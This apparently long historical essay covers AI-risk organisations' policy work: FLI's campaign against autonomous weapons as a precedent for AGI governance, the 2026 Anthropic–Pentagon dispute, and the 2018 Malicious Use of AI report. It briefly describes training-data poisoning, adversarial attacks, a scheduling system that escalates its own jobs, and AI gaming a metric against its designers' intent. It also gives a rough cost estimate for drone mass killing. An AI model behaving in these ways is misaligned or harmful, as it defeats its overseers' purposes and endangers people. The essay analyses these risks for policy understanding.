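He listed other similarities between autonomous weapons and AGI. Governments and armies will certainly take part in developing the weapons and may well take part in developing AGI. Both technologies encourage secrecy, and both make it unclear who is responsible for a machine's decision. Early versions of both are dangerous because they make mistakes; a weapon might mistake a bus for a troop carrier, for instance. Later versions are dangerous because they are competent enough to be misused, as a weapon would be if it could find exactly the people a dictator wants dead.

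There is also a technical parallel between autonomous weapons and advanced AI. Commanders want to know in advance what a weapon will do. But if the enemy also has autonomous weapons, its software can exploit any predictable behavior, so designers will want a weapon that its owner can predict and the enemy can't. Aguirre expected opposing machines to react to each other unpredictably and too fast for anyone to step in. He suggested that researchers study whether a system can be both controllable and hard to exploit, since the answer would matter in a world with several competing AGIs. One commenter who worked on technical AI safety liked the essay but saw nothing in it that would change his research.

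The diplomatic case is stronger. Aguirre thought that the methods and institutions for governing AGI were unlikely to appear quickly or from nowhere. Bodies such as the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that has published principles on AI, leave out military questions because that makes agreement easier. This means they avoid the conflicts that would matter most in a race to AGI. Talks on autonomous weapons have to address those conflicts, and in 2020 the conditions looked favorable. The public disliked the weapons, and few companies made money from them. Leading AI researchers had also voted on the Asilomar principles, a list that FLI published in 2017, and gave the most support to the one against an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons.

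Aguirre would have started by banning weapons that are prone to abuse and give major powers little advantage, such as small antipersonnel drones. He did not object to automatic missile defenses on ships.

The argument assumes that weapons are an easier case than AGI, which isn't obvious. An army that gives up autonomous weapons gives up something useful. An AGI that nobody can control is no use even to the government that builds it, so rivals have a shared interest in preventing it that they lack with drones. But a government that doubts misalignment will see AGI as far more valuable than any drone and will be less willing to hold back. How well a weapons treaty prepares governments to govern AGI may therefore depend on whether officials take misalignment seriously, and the weapons campaign did not discuss misalignment with them.

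### Earlier statements of the same reason

Aguirre's essay appeared five years after the weapons letter and three years after the film. The earliest clear statement of the precedent argument seems to date from June 2020, only five months before the essay. *FLI's Position on Autonomous Weapons* (Jones, 2020) described the weapons as an early test of whether countries could avoid AI arms races. If they could not prevent this one, Jones wrote, it was "nearly impossible to see" how they would avoid a reckless, winner-take-all race towards AGI. Jones also made a moral version of the argument, that once the world accepts that software may decide to kill, it will be hard to insist on human responsibility in subtler cases, such as court judgments and medical care.

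FLI's writing from 2017 gives other reasons. For *Is an AI Arms Race Inevitable?*, Conn (2017) asked researchers about the Asilomar principle on weapons. They talked about cheap weapons of mass destruction, terrorists, and what Walsh called "stupid AI" that could not tell soldiers from civilians. Selman came closest to the later argument when he hoped that discussing the arms race might "bring people together in a positive way", but he was talking about an agreement on weapons. Conn left races between AI companies for a later article on a separate principle.

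In *Why Banning Killer AI Is Easier Said Than Done*, an excerpt from his 2017 book *Life 3.0*, Tegmark also argued from the dangers of the weapons themselves. He told the story of Vasili Arkhipov, an officer on a Soviet submarine near Cuba in 1962. The captain had decided to launch a nuclear torpedo, but three officers had to agree, and Arkhipov refused. Tegmark asked readers to imagine the same submarine with nobody on board.

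FLI probably opposed autonomous weapons because its members thought them dangerous, and wrote down the precedent argument when it had to justify the work to allies with other priorities. The reasons it gave in 2017 were sufficient without any concern about AGI. People at FLI may still have had AGI in mind all along and kept quiet about it, since few members of the public would want to ban a weapon as practice for something else. By 2020 the precedent argument was certainly more than an afterthought, because Aguirre described it as particularly important to FLI.

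### Mass killing and escalation

Aguirre gave two further reasons, which would hold even if nobody ever built AGI. One was Russell's claim that small armed drones could be weapons of mass destruction, because one person with hardly any help could use them to kill many people.

Aguirre also estimated what such an attack would cost. If a mass-produced drone costs $100 and half the drones kill their targets, each death costs $200. Aguirre doubled this to $400 to cover delivery. Killing 100,000 people would then take 200,000 drones and cost $40 million. He compared this with a nuclear warhead, which costs tens to hundreds of millions of dollars after billions in development. A 100-kiloton warhead on downtown San Francisco would kill an estimated 200,000 people. At $400 per death, drones could kill as many for $80 million. The cost per death is similar, but an attacker using drones doesn't need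 a nuclear program.

The cost of such an attack depends heavily on how many drones succeed. A skeptical commenter pointed out that drones in this price range can fly only about 100 meters, that most people are indoors or in vehicles at any given time, and that the first explosions would warn everyone else. If one drone in 20 succeeded, the cost would rise to $4,000 per death, or $400 million for 100,000 deaths. Many governments could still afford that, but few terrorist groups could. Aguirre replied that the commenter assumed little progress in attack and heavy spending on defense, but he agreed that small states were a much greater danger than terrorists.

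Aguirre's other reason was the risk of escalation. Autonomous weapons make an attack cheaper, less risky for the attacker and harder to trace, and they may react to a false alarm before anyone can intervene. Any of these could start or widen a war between nuclear powers. Defenders of the weapons answer that machines would spare soldiers' lives, so he compared that benefit with the risk of such a war.

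Suppose that a war between human armies would kill N soldiers, and that the probability of it leading to a nuclear war, which would kill M people, is Pn. If machines replace all the soldiers, none of them die in the original fighting, but the probability of nuclear war changes to Py. The expected deaths are then:

- with human soldiers: N + PnM
- with machines: PyM

Replacing the soldiers therefore changes expected deaths by (Py − Pn)M − N. Aguirre's essay has (Py − Pn)(M − N) instead, which must be a slip. That product is positive for any rise in probability, so it leaves out the soldiers' lives that the machines save.

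The corrected formula still supports Aguirre's argument. He put N at tens of thousands at most and M at between one and seven billion. With N = 50,000 and M = 1 billion, a rise of 0.005 percentage points in the probability of nuclear war, or one chance in 20,000, cancels out the lives the machines save. A rise of 0.001 points leaves a net gain of 40,000 lives, and a rise of 0.01 points leaves a net loss of 50,000.

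This comparison assumes that machines save every soldier, which favors automation, but also that they make nuclear war more likely, which some people dispute. The skeptical commenter thought that incidents might escalate less often if the first losses were machines. If so, Py could be lower than Pn, and automation would save lives both by replacing soldiers and by making nuclear war less likely. Aguirre, however, cited Scharre, a critic of FLI's own film, who had concluded in his dissertation that widespread use of fully autonomous weapons would probably undermine stability.

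The comparison also covers only one war. The commenter noted that about 87,000 people a year were dying in conflicts involving states. If automation prevented a quarter of those deaths, it would save about 650,000 lives over three decades. Aguirre cited estimates of 0.5% to 20% for the chance of a nuclear war between major powers in the next few decades, and calculated that raising this chance by a tenth would add between 500,000 and 150 million expected deaths. The lives saved would outnumber those deaths only at the very bottom of the range. Nobody can measure such small changes in the probability of nuclear war, so the calculation doesn't settle whether autonomous weapons are too dangerous, but their defenders need a better argument than that the weapons would save soldiers' lives.

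### The objections on LessWrong

Ben Pace and Oliver Habryka, who help run LessWrong, wrote the most probing replies to *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care*. Both took the danger from AGI seriously, so they judged the weapons campaign by its own long-term purpose.

Pace doubted that the first powerful AGI would come from the military. He thought there was at least a 30% chance that its makers would be trying to do science and engineering or to sell profitable services, and he didn't see how a treaty about warfare would help with that. Aguirre agreed that in this case the weapons work would set less of a precedent and that work at bodies like the OECD would be more relevant. But since nobody knew who would build AGI first, he wanted to prepare for several possibilities. Pace has turned out to be right about who would build the most capable systems, because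 commercial laboratories lead the field. But armies have since become their customers, so the military questions are relevant again.

Pace also feared that a weapons treaty would achieve little and use up the goodwill that countries and companies had for regulating AI. Aguirre saw no reason to think that goodwill was limited. He thought one agreement makes the next easier by creating precedents and procedures. He admitted that goodwill might be more like political capital, which a party can use only once, and said that if he had to choose, a treaty on powerful AI would clearly matter more. Pace explained that he meant goodwill between regulators and the people they regulate. He thought that if a pointless and costly rule on military AI came first, companies would expect more rules like it and resist later regulation.

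Pace was equally doubtful about keeping a "human in the loop", the usual proposal for controlling these weapons, because an official could sit in an office and press "confirm" every time without understanding what the system was doing. Aguirre conceded that good rules would be hard to write, but said that the experts FLI had brought together had produced many good ideas. Tegmark's book describes a case in which human approval failed to prevent the kind of mistake that worried Pace. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The captain had approved the shot, but under time pressure he relied on a confusing system that had reported the climbing airliner as descending.

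Habryka objected that most regulation does more harm than good and that FLI had never shown that a law on autonomous weapons would be an exception. Viral films and strong rhetoric did not reassure him that anyone had asked how such a law might backfire. In his view, if campaigners backed a bad law on weapons, officials would have less reason to trust the same people when they later asked for action on alignment. Pace agreed that campaigners should write a workable proposal before starting a campaign.

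Aguirre answered that armies would have some policy on autonomous weapons whether or not FLI pushed for a treaty. He compared the treaty he wanted to the bans on biological weapons and on nuclear weapons in space, which he thought had done almost nothing but good. Habryka, who had once interviewed lawyers about the space treaty for FHI, remembered it as "a giant mess". Aguirre's point about existing policy is a good one, but it doesn't answer the objection about trust, which concerns the quality of FLI's own proposals. Jones's paper was better on this than the film because it described options short of a ban, such as political declarations and national reviews of new weapons, but it left open how much human control would count as "meaningful".

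### Anthropic and the Defense Department

In 2026 a contract dispute over autonomous weapons, not a treaty, affected how the United States treats advanced AI. Anthropic, an AI company founded by former OpenAI staff in 2021, supplied its Claude models to the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarizes the background from a later court opinion. Anthropic's contracts barred the department from using its models to wage lethal autonomous warfare or to monitor Americans en masse. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept it. *Hegseth issues an ultimatum to 'woke AI' startup Anthropic* (Angelo, 2026) reported that $200 million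 was at stake.

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) refused on the grounds that current AI was too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons and that proper guardrails did not exist. He allowed that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" and said Anthropic had offered to help make the systems more reliable. FLI's position is different. Aguirre had called it "a deep moral error" to let machines decide to kill, and he expected some of the dangers to grow as the weapons improved. Amodei's objection would weaken as they improved, so a limit based on it is a poor precedent for AGI, where the main fear concerns very capable systems.

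The department reacted angrily. Emil Michael, an undersecretary, called Amodei "a liar" with a "God complex", according to Fortune (2026). On March 3 Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, a label that Amodei said the government had never applied to an American company. Three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Anthropic says the decision has cost it billions of dollars in business (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

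Some people had made a version of the goodwill objection to Aguirre, saying that opposing autonomous weapons would antagonize the American military and reduce the campaigners' influence on other matters. He called the idea "terribly misguided". After 2026 it looks more reasonable, although Anthropic's experience is an imperfect test of it. The company was refusing a customer's terms, half the dispute was about surveillance, and the administration was already attacking AI safeguards as "woke". Its refusal also won it support. In the Future of Life Institute's *Statement from Max Tegmark on the Department of War’s ultimatum* (2026), Tegmark praised Anthropic, OpenAI and researchers from across the industry for defending the same limits. He added that people's safety should not depend on a company's internal policy and called for a legal ban. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide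 Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) also cited the dispute as a reason for governments to act.

Pace's doubts about the human in the loop also seem well founded. The department said publicly that it had no intention of removing people from targeting decisions, but Fortune pointed out that the two sides might define "autonomous" differently. If an official pressing "confirm" counts as keeping a person in the decision, the department could keep its promise and still use Claude in ways that Anthropic thought it had ruled out.

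The courts have disagreed. In August 2026 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down a parallel designation under another law, finding that the government had wanted to "make a public example out of Anthropic". In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the original designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that a model with too many restrictions might shut down during a military operation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Constantin, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) judged a rehearing likely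 in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher and former CSER director, told Fortune in February that coercing the company would set "a very dangerous precedent". If the September ruling stands, the American military may exclude an AI developer as a security risk because of the safety limits it openly places on its product. A dispute about autonomous weapons would then have set a precedent for governing advanced AI, but it would discourage the kind of restraint Aguirre hoped to promote.

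His expectation of an easy win also looks less realistic now. The skeptical commenter had warned that autonomous weapons would become harder to restrict as they became more useful in battle, and the war in Ukraine has since given armies much more reason to want them. Brazil's ambassador at the Geneva conference in November 2026 told reporters that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy", according to ABC News.

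Governments have begun discussing advanced AI without first agreeing on a weapons treaty. In September 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, world leaders at the UN called for restraint in the race to superintelligence, and heads of state issued a joint "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". Such calls are much easier to make than treaties, so Jones may still be right that countries unable to stop a weapons race will be unable to stop a race to AGI.

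## The 2018 report on malicious use of AI

In 2018, researchers from several AI-risk organizations published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), a report of about 100 pages. It surveyed the attacks that AI might make possible within five years and proposed ways to prevent them. It covered dangers that a treaty on autonomous weapons would do little about, such as criminals using AI for fraud or a government using it to watch its own citizens. Miles Brundage studied AI policy at FHI and Shahar Avin was a researcher at CSER, two institutes better known for studying the risk of human extinction.

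### The Oxford workshop

The project began with a workshop on "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence", which Brundage and Avin chaired in Oxford on February 19 and 20, 2017. On the first day, specialists in cybersecurity, AI and robotics gave talks that emphasized neglected dangers, and small groups then worked out possible attacks and defenses. On the second day, some participants voted on which defenses looked useful and practical. Brundage, Avin and others wrote a draft from the workshop notes and further research, and sent it to all the participants.

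The list of participants has 36 names, including Ross Anderson, a Cambridge expert on computer security, Rebecca Crootof, a Yale legal scholar who had written about autonomous weapons, and Ulrike Franke, an Oxford researcher on drones. But 15 of the 36, among them Tallinn and Krakovna, came from FHI, CSER, OpenAI, Open Philanthropy or FLI. When the report appeared a year later, 15 of its 26 authors belonged to these organizations. Cussins (2018), in *How to Prepare for the Malicious Use of AI*, a summary for FLI's website, counted 14 institutions among the authors, so outsiders were well represented, but AI-risk organizations had started the project, and FLI paid for part of the work with a grant.

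Some of the authors did technical work on alignment. Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, and Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford had helped write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), about how machine learning systems can cause unintended harm. Others had no special interest in advanced AI. Two worked for Endgame, a cybersecurity company, and Peter Eckersley came from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which defends civil liberties online.

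Paul Scharre was also an author, two months after he had attacked "Slaughterbots" in print. The report partly supports each side of that dispute. One of its examples of a finely targeted attack is a swarm of drones that uses facial recognition to kill particular people in a crowd, much as in the film. But the report also said that opposition from key states made a strong ban unlikely in the near term, and that arms control would probably not stop determined terrorists, as Scharre had argued. It suggested treating potentially lethal drones somewhat like guns, with restrictions on who may buy them. Cussins was closer to FLI's position when she wrote that governments might want to "prohibit sales of lethal autonomous weapons".

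### What the authors left out

Brundage and colleagues considered only technology that already existed, at least as a research demonstration, or that was plausible within five years. They also considered only cases in which a person or organization uses an AI system, or tampers with one, to undermine someone else's security. Either limit alone would have excluded most worries about misalignment, since nobody intends misalignment and few people expected a dangerous case of it by 2023.

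*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* described AI safety as an adjacent field that tries to make AI systems reliably achieve the goals their designers and users intend. It cited five works on the subject, including FLI's research priorities. It said that the AI safety literature "focuses on unintended harms", while its own subject was intentional ones. An official who read the passage would have learned that the field of AI safety existed, but not why anyone thought unintended harms might be catastrophic.

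*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* also excluded indirect harms, such as mass unemployment, and two dangers that come from competition between people who mean no harm. One is a "race to the bottom", in which rival groups neglect AI safety to get ahead of each other. The other is a conflict that spirals out of control because autonomous weapons react faster and faster. The report described these threats as "real, important, and urgent" but beyond its scope. Aguirre later based much of his case for a weapons treaty on the two dangers from competition.

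In its conclusion, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* returned to advanced AI. It acknowledged that much had already been published about accidents with highly capable systems, then turned to their deliberate misuse. Because an intelligent system can serve many goals, somebody could hack an existing system or build a new one to pursue a dangerous goal. If that took little expertise, powerful AI would have a "just add your own goals" property, and the damage would depend on "whose bidding" the system was doing.

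*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* cites Bostrom's *Superintelligence* for the point about goals, which Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom used the thesis to argue that a superintelligent machine need not care about anything people value. The report uses it to support the fear that such a machine will obey the wrong person. The report's only discussion of the distant future therefore assumes that people can control the machine, at least well enough for a criminal to use it, although control was the problem that most worried its sponsors.

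*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* includes how to talk about AI in its list of topics for further research. It calls for "succinct and compelling narratives" that combine optimism with a level-headed view of the risks. It describes both the "robot apocalypse" and its opposite, the "automation boon", as narratives with obvious shortcomings, and asks whether "dual-use", meaning usable for both beneficial and harmful ends, might be more productive. This is the closest the report comes to stating that misuse was a framing as well as a subject. It is only one question in a long research agenda, though, and its publication suggests that the framing was not a hidden strategy.

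### How AI changes attacks

The analysis starts from six properties of AI that matter for security:

- It is dual-use. A drone that delivers packages needs much the same abilities as one that delivers explosives.
- It is efficient and scalable. Once a system can do a task, more computing power or more copies will let it do the task many more times.
- It can exceed human ability, as it already had in chess and Go.
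- It can make an attacker more anonymous and more distant from the victim.
- It spreads quickly, because other researchers often reproduce a new algorithm within days or weeks.
- It has weaknesses of its own that nobody knows how to fix.

The last property includes some of the problems that alignment researchers study. An attacker can slip bad examples into a system's training data, or alter a few pixels so that a self-driving car fails to recognize a stop sign. An attacker can also exploit flaws in the goals designers give a system. The report cites *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* on such flaws, a paper that treats badly specified goals as dangerous even without an attacker.

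Brundage and colleagues concluded from these properties that AI would expand existing threats, introduce new ones, and make attacks more effective, more finely targeted and harder to trace. Their best example is email fraud. Criminals have to choose between sending the same crude message to a huge number of people, almost all of whom will ignore it, and studying one person in order to pose as a friend or colleague, which works much better but takes skilled labor.

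Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that one crude message in 100,000 succeeds, while one tailored message in ten succeeds but takes two hours to prepare. In a 40-hour week, a criminal could send a million crude messages and find ten victims, or send 20 tailored ones and find two. If software could prepare a tailored message every second, it would produce 144,000 in the same 40 hours. Even if these succeeded only a hundredth as often as the handmade ones, the criminal would find 144 victims.

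Besides increasing the number of victims, AI lets people who lack the skill attempt this kind of fraud, and they may not need to speak the victim's language. It also becomes worthwhile to target people who have too little money to justify two hours of a criminal's time. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* cited some evidence that this was coming. Researchers at the security company ZeroFox had built a system that wrote tweets to suit each recipient's interests, and many recipients clicked on the links. Russian hackers had sent tailored messages to more than 10,000 Twitter users in the US Defense Department, which probably took a great deal of human effort.

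Other attacks would be new because people cannot carry them out without AI. Most people can't imitate a stranger's voice convincingly, and no team of pilots could steer every drone in a swarm of thousands. Defenders would also create new targets by using AI. If one server directs many autonomous weapons, an attacker who takes over the server could turn all of them on civilians or on their owner's troops.

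*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* sorts attacks into three domains by what they threaten. Digital security covers hacking and fraud, physical security covers attacks with drones and other robots, and political security covers surveillance, propaganda and faked recordings. Short stories illustrate each domain. In one, a cleaning robot joins the others at a German ministry and sweeps floors with them until it recognizes the finance minister, then approaches her and explodes. The police trace it to an office supply store, where somebody paid cash for it. In another, a man who has complained online about corruption and ordered smoke bombs for a protest is arrested at work because a "predictive civil disruption system" has flagged him.

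"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" left open whether attackers or defenders would gain the advantage. It predicted that software would be easier to secure than people, who can be manipulated however good their computers are. It also predicted that protection would be uneven. Governments and large companies could pay for defenses, while small businesses, poorer countries and ordinary people would depend on whatever the big technology companies built into their products, as they already did with spam filters.

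### The recommendations

The four main recommendations were cautious. Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers. Researchers should take the dual-use nature of their work seriously and warn the relevant people when they can foresee harmful applications. The field should borrow good practices from areas with more experience of such problems, especially computer security. A wider range of people should join the discussion.

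The first two recommendations came from a worry at the workshop that policymakers who did not understand the technology might write bad rules. Researchers might avoid discussing malicious use for fear of tarnishing their field or bringing premature regulation, and policymakers would then understand the technology even less. The organizers of the 2015 weapons letter had used the same concern for the field's reputation to recruit researchers to a campaign, but Brundage and colleagues had to persuade researchers that their own ordinary work could be part of the problem.

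The report included its more controversial ideas among the topics for further research. AI researchers usually published everything, often including their code. The report asked whether some results should go through a risk assessment before publication, or be shared only with organizations that met certain standards. It raised the possibility of "central access", in which customers use an AI system over the internet without obtaining the system itself. It also warned companies not to use security as an excuse for keeping commercial secrets.

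Several of these measures would also help against misalignment. The report recommended that developers use "red teams", which attack a system to find its faults, and discussed whether mathematical proof could establish that an AI system pursues the goals its designers specified. It also discussed when it would be feasible to monitor the hardware, data and talent that AI requires. A government able to monitor these to stop criminals could also keep track of companies building very advanced systems.

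### Why Avin and Brundage chose misuse

A week after the report came out, Avin gave a lecture in Cambridge. In his slides, *Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2018), he sorted risks by whether anyone intends the harm and by how soon it might happen, and suggested reading for each combination. For near-term accidents, he listed *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which describes simple simulated worlds for testing whether AI behaves safely.

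| | Accident risk ("AI safety") | Malicious use risk ("AI security") |
|---|---|---|
| Near term | *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*; *AI Safety Gridworlds* | Brundage and colleagues |
| Long term | Bostrom's *Superintelligence* | a sad face |

The table is good evidence that Avin believed he was filling a gap. People in his field had written about accidents in both periods, while the only work he listed on malicious use was the report he had just finished. Authors tend to exaggerate how new their work is, and the report was not entirely new. Brundage and colleagues mentioned a recent study of AI and American national security that covered similar topics, and one of its writers, Gregory Allen, also co-wrote the report. But Brundage and colleagues said that nobody had yet analyzed AI and malicious intent as a whole. The sad face suggests that Avin thought the work was far from complete.

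He discussed misalignment openly in the same lecture, teaching the orthogonality thesis and the argument that systems with very different goals will tend to seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on. He also gave an example of how an accident might begin. A technology company trains software to assign computing jobs to its machines and rewards it for finishing high-priority jobs quickly. The software works well for months. Then an engineer changes a setting to deal with a memory shortage, and a feedback loop leads the software to start more and more high-priority jobs of its own.

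Avin also discussed misuse with insiders. In September 2017 he recorded an interview with a group of expert forecasters, and CSER's *Shahar Avin on NonProphets podcast* (2017) lists artificial general intelligence, the "value-alignment problem" and threats to political security among the topics. That autumn he also presented the workshop's findings at a conference of effective altruists, in a talk posted as "Shahar Avin: Near-term AI security risks, and what to do about them" (EA Global, 2017). Effective altruists were about as willing as any audience to hear about misalignment, so he would have had little reason to talk to them about misuse if it had been only a more respectable substitute.

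Misuse appealed to listeners outside the field. In March 2018 Brundage and Avin discussed the report on *The Cyberlaw Podcast*, a program about cybersecurity law. Its host, Baker (2018), called the conversation "excellent and mostly grounded" and introduced its subject as a threat that could grow out of the cybersecurity arms race. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), by contrast, paired the report with alignment research. That month Avin appeared on FLI's podcast with Krakovna, who worked on alignment, in an episode that FLI's *Navigating AI Safety* describes as running from malicious use to accidents. According to the *FLI March 2018 Newsletter* (2018), they talked about automated fraud and Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being useful once it becomes a target. This tendency is one reason an AI system may satisfy its score while defeating its designers' purpose.

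Brundage explained his reasons more fully in *A.I. Policy and Public Perception* (2018), an interview on the podcast of the startup investor Y Combinator. He presented the report as an answer to a real and growing problem. While he and his colleagues were writing about faked video in general, faked pornographic videos began to spread, and the team added a passage about them. He also said that existential risk was a major motivation for much of FHI's work, but not all of it.

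Brundage also gave a strategic reason when the interviewer, Craig Cannon, asked how short-term and long-term concerns fit together. He said that solving some of the nearer problems might "set a positive precedent for solving the longer ones". It would also create a community of people who knew how to work on AI policy, connect them with policymakers, and build expertise within governments. Aguirre later made a similar argument for a weapons treaty. Brundage's argument depended less on the policy succeeding, because officials can gain expertise from working on misuse even if the resulting policies fail, whereas a failed treaty sets no useful precedent.

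He thought some of the technical problems overlapped too. Today's systems sometimes discriminate unfairly, and he saw this as a failure to make them follow human values, a problem researchers would face again with more powerful systems. If researchers learned to make AI transparent, a country might one day prove to its rivals that its most advanced system had no hostile goals. He compared this to the inspections and satellites that had helped the United States and the Soviet Union verify arms control agreements.

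By February 2019 Brundage had moved to OpenAI and rejected the distinction between short and long term more firmly. He spoke to 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to effective altruists, on the day OpenAI announced GPT-2. In *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope of keeping up with AI advances*, he called the distinction "super overblown" and admitted that he had helped spread it. He argued that both would involve the same companies and governments, and that the same policies might suit both, such as building ties between laboratories or managing computing power.

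Much of this depends on whether AI develops gradually or suddenly. Brundage thought the old division came from an overconfident belief that AI would matter little until it suddenly mattered enormously. If progress is gradual, officials who deal with fraud and fake videos will gain experience with systems as they become more dangerous. If a system makes a sudden leap, experience with its much weaker predecessors may be of little use. Brundage believed that evidence for the gradual view was accumulating, and the steady improvement of language models since then has mostly supported him. Even if progress is gradual, though, people who have learned to stop criminals may not recognize a system that misbehaves without a criminal directing it.

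The five-year limit may also have had a practical purpose. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director and the report's third author, told 80,000 Hours that he spent about half his time talking to policymakers and others about AI. He said they found it very helpful when he described where the technology might go over the next four to five years, "because they think over that timeline". The report's limit suited them, though he did not say it was chosen for that reason.

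### The criticism from Zwetsloot and Dafoe

In his lecture, Avin classed "race dynamics" as long-term malicious use, although companies and countries can race without malice. The label fit poorly because he had only two kinds of risk to choose from. A year after the report, Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that this division hid an important set of dangers.

They objected that the categories of misuse and accident both direct attention to the last step before the harm. An analyst thinking about misuse will look at the person who misused the technology, and one thinking about accidents will look at the system that failed. The remedies are then ethical guidelines, restrictions on dangerous technology, better engineering or punishment. These make sense if changing one person's behavior would greatly reduce the risk, but in many situations it would not, because someone else in the same position would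 face the same pressures. They suggested that after an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off.

Their historical example is the outbreak of the First World War. European armies relied on railroads with interlocking timetables, so a government had to mobilize quickly and completely or not at all. Historians disagree about whether this helped turn a crisis into a general war. If it did, the railroads contributed to the disaster while working as intended, and nobody misused them.

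AI might have a similar effect on nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side being able to retaliate after an attack. If one country becomes much better at tracking another's missile submarines by using AI to analyze sensor data, the second country may feel pressure in a crisis to escalate before it loses its submarines, even if it does not want war. AI would then have made war more likely, even if it played no part in the fighting.

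This criticism came from within the same circle. Dafoe was an author of the 2018 report, and he and Zwetsloot thanked Brundage and three other authors for their help. The criticism is also a little unfair, because the report did mention the race to the bottom before setting it aside. But it did so in the section on scope, not in the executive summary, which is probably as far as many officials read. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a later post that Jess Whittlestone helped write, repeats the complaint that the two-part division "misses a great deal".

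By leaving out both accidents and competition, Brundage and colleagues left out the part of the misalignment problem that governments were best placed to address. A race to develop AI can turn an unsolved technical problem into a disaster. Although governments can't do much about the mathematics of alignment, they can reduce the pressure to race, for example by making every company meet the same safety standard.

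### The forecasts by 2026

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* warned that its scenarios were not definite forecasts and that some might not be possible within five years. Its broadest prediction was that malicious use would increase as AI use in general increased. Criminals use electricity and computer networks because everyone does, and the report expected the same of AI. Malicious use has since increased. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) reported a surge in harmful incidents as a result of wider AI use, though this covers all harm from AI, not just deliberate attacks.

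*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, published in early 2018, identified no publicly documented cyberattack that used AI, outside experiments by security researchers. In a survey at Black Hat, a hackers' conference, 62% of respondents had expected such attacks within a year. Nobody can say whether they were right, since a victim may not be able to tell if a person or a machine wrote a fraudulent message. Language models later made fraud and simple malware much easier to produce, but ChatGPT did not appear until November 2022, three months before the end of the report's five-year forecast period. OpenAI began publishing reports on how people abused its models in about 2024. The 2018 report was right about the direction, but somewhat early about when such attacks would become common.

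*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) was also right to put the expansion of old threats first. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that attackers typically combine AI with older tools such as websites and social media accounts. That fits the example of email fraud, in which AI does the time-consuming part of a familiar crime.

The 2018 report left open whether AI would favor attackers or defenders, and the question is still in dispute. In 2025 Gregory Allen interviewed Brundage and Chris Rohlf, a security engineer at Meta, and they discussed whether AI was tipping the balance. The program notes in CSIS's *AI, Cybersecurity, and Securing Model Weights with Miles Brundage and Chris Rohlf* also describe protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, as a critical challenge. The 2018 report had anticipated this problem, warning that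 well-funded attackers could use espionage to steal AI code that developers had chosen not to release.

The forecast about faked recordings in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* came true soonest. The report predicted that AI would weaken the idea that "seeing is believing", and faked videos of real people were spreading before it was finished. Its scenarios featured state leaders appearing to make inflammatory remarks, but the first fakes to spread widely were pornographic. According to the report, methods of recording and authentication still had an edge over forgery in 2018. That edge has largely gone for ordinary viewers, because cheap software can now produce realistic faces, voices and video. The report also predicted that guilty people would find it easier to dismiss genuine recordings as fakes.

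Automated propaganda also arrived. OpenAI described a Chinese influence operation and noted that such operators may use different AI models at different stages of their work. It is much harder to know how many people the propaganda persuades. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* included the same caveat about the simpler political bots of its time.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* has been partly right about drones so far. It predicted that attack would outpace defense, because software for navigation and face recognition was already free, while defenses were expensive and could protect only important sites. The war in Ukraine has supported that prediction. But the report's main concern was individuals and small groups, who could do far more damage if one person could launch many autonomous drones at once. Terrorists have not yet managed such an attack on a large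 scale.

Brundage had made more cautious claims about robot attacks when speaking for himself. He told Y Combinator that physical attacks are often harder because the attacker has to buy hardware and the machine has to make sense of its surroundings. He worried more about a cyberattack that combined the scale of software with a human hacker's ability to adapt. That order, with digital attacks first and physical ones later, has proved a better guide than the report's equal treatment of its three domains.

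The most obvious omission is biological weapons. A specialist in biological risk attended the workshop, and "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" cites biologists' debates about dangerous research as a model for AI, but it has no section on biological weapons. Later writers on catastrophic misuse have often put them near the top of their lists, with terrorists using AI to design a deadly pathogen. The omission is some evidence against the idea that the report's examples were chosen to be as frightening as possible to get attention for AI risk.

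The report more accurately predicted how developers would respond. It forecast growing limits on access to powerful AI, and the leading American companies now offer their best systems mainly through the kind of central access it described. OpenAI can discover and ban abusive customers because they have to use its servers, but an attacker can switch to another company's model or download one that nobody monitors. In 2018, AI laboratories still rarely held back their work because of what other people might do with it. OpenAI, where three of the report's authors worked, did so with GPT-2 a year later.

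## OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019

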